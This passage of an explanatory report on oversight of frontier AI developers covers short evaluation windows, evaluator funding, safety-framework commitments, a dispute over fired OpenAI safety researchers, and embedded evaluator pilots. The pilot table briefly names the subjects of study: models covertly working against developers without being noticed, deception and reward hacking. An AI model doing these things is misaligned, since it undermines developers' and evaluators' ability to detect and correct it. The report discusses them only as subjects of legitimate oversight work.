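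SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had even less time with GPT-6 Astra. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days before the launch but gave it four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions evaluators work under, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had, so any failure to find a dangerous ability is less reassuring.

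Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the short notice on the companies' bargaining power and argued that only a legal mandate would change it. Evaluators who refuse poor terms may lose the work to someone who accepts them.

### Who pays the evaluators

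Refusing payment from developers removes one source of pressure on an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and CNBC reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. METR still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties could make METR more lenient towards Anthropic or harsher on its rivals, but the critics would have a stronger case if they could cite a METR result that another evaluator had failed to confirm.

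Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting company Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work, and NPR points out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. That relationship appears to breach the researchers' condition about other significant business.

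Anthropic's own criteria are looser on this point. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially, but a company as large as Accenture could meet that condition and still have a lot to lose from an unfavourable report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that even if an auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may fear that a critical report will cost it future business.

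Anthropic accepts that direct payment isn't a good long-term solution and says the money should eventually come from a pool or from governments. A pool would weaken the link between a developer and its evaluator. But somebody would still have to choose which evaluators to fund, and a pool run by the developers could favour lenient ones. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants the government to license evaluators so that they have less reason to approve everything to keep their customers.

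### What developers have promised in writing

A developer could commit in advance to letting outsiders repeat its evaluations. The natural place for that commitment is its safety framework, which is its policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

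The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 39% on risk analysis and evaluation and 54% overall. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company that cooperates closely with evaluators without promising to do so gets little credit. They also cover much besides outside checks. More importantly for evaluators, Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies keep discretion over major decisions by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". If a promise is worded that way, an outsider who is refused access can't show that the company broke it.

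California's SB-53 could discourage firmer promises. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework. What counts as a violation is still legally unclear, but a company that commits to outside replication takes on a risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids. A legal minimum for such commitments would remove that disadvantage.

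### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company could see the failed runs and discarded scores that never appear in a launch announcement. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators at the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same access to evaluators at OpenAI.

Anthropic went first, describing the access planned for Accenture's staff as comparable to an employee's. It would let them watch models develop during training, speak to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

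On 1 October, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had all been posting about AI safety in the preceding weeks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the accusation included passing material to an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, though the Journal didn't say the dismissals were connected to it.

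Balesni and Korbak gave a different account, saying they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. The three also published an open letter asking OpenAI to protect open discussion of safety and preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

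OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said its investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter", that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it would remain very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It declined to discuss individual employment matters in detail.

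Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and with whom. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give evaluators information they need. The dispute matters for future evaluations whichever side is right, because evaluators rely on employees to tell them which records exist and where the problems are, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less.

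OpenAI announced its own embedded evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists what each group will examine and the main restrictions that the groups, OpenAI or reporters have described:

| Evaluator | Subject | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they can speak to |
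| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking | Six weeks; no published results about internal-only models |

Transluce has published the clearest account of its terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce controls the rest of the text and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board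 will get the full version of the report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine. According to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to withhold confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

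These disclosure rights are valuable because a reader who knows that OpenAI refused a particular request can give the conclusion less weight, whereas an unexplained gap could easily be mistaken for a clean result. But disclosure doesn't replace the missing evidence, and a redaction that hides why an evaluator reached its conclusion would also prevent others from checking it.

OpenAI hasn't yet delivered the employee-level access that Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to staff. Her comments come from an NPR report reposted as HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation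 is suing OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company so much control over what the evaluators see.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Thezvi accepts that the four groups are credible and is glad the pilots are happening, but says none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will test the original pledge better than a six-week pilot.

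### Whether the rules cover capability scores

The new arrangements are mostly about safety, so they leave ordinary benchmark scores unchecked. The voluntary White House accord, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes a pledge to monitor the capabilities of AI systems, but the companies do that monitoring themselves. NPR describes the outside auditor's job under the accord as assessing safety practices. OpenAI similarly says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that it agreed to independent assessments of "our safety controls".

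OpenAI's four pilots fit this description, since they cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is broader because it includes evaluating models as well as testing their safeguards. It could therefore cover capabilities, but its stated purpose is to verify safety and identify risks.

In September, California's governor signed two bills about independent verification organisations. One creates a framework for them, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Under the general model, which Fathom designed, the government licenses these organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would use the same approach nationally. OpenAI supports that part of the bill and says it would prefer federal requirements to state ones.

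Safety testing and capability testing overlap when the capability itself is dangerous. SecureBio has to measure what a model can do in biology before anyone can decide whether its safeguards are strong enough, so a rule that requires safety testing could also require that measurement. Such a rule would be harder to apply to scores in algebra, spreadsheet work or software repair, which fill launch announcements and influence customers.

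Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants evaluators to give it time to fix what they find before they publish. This makes sense for security flaws that attackers could use. A wrong benchmark score creates no comparable danger, and delaying its correction would leave customers relying on it during the weeks when interest in a new model is highest.

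Embedded evaluators could check capability scores with little extra access. METR is already due to sample records of training and test runs from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If an evaluator could also see every run behind the scores in a launch table, it could report how many there were, which harness each one used, and whether the published score was typical. Publication terms would also have to change. Under its current terms, Transluce couldn't publish such a check for an internal-only model, even if OpenAI had already announced that model's results.
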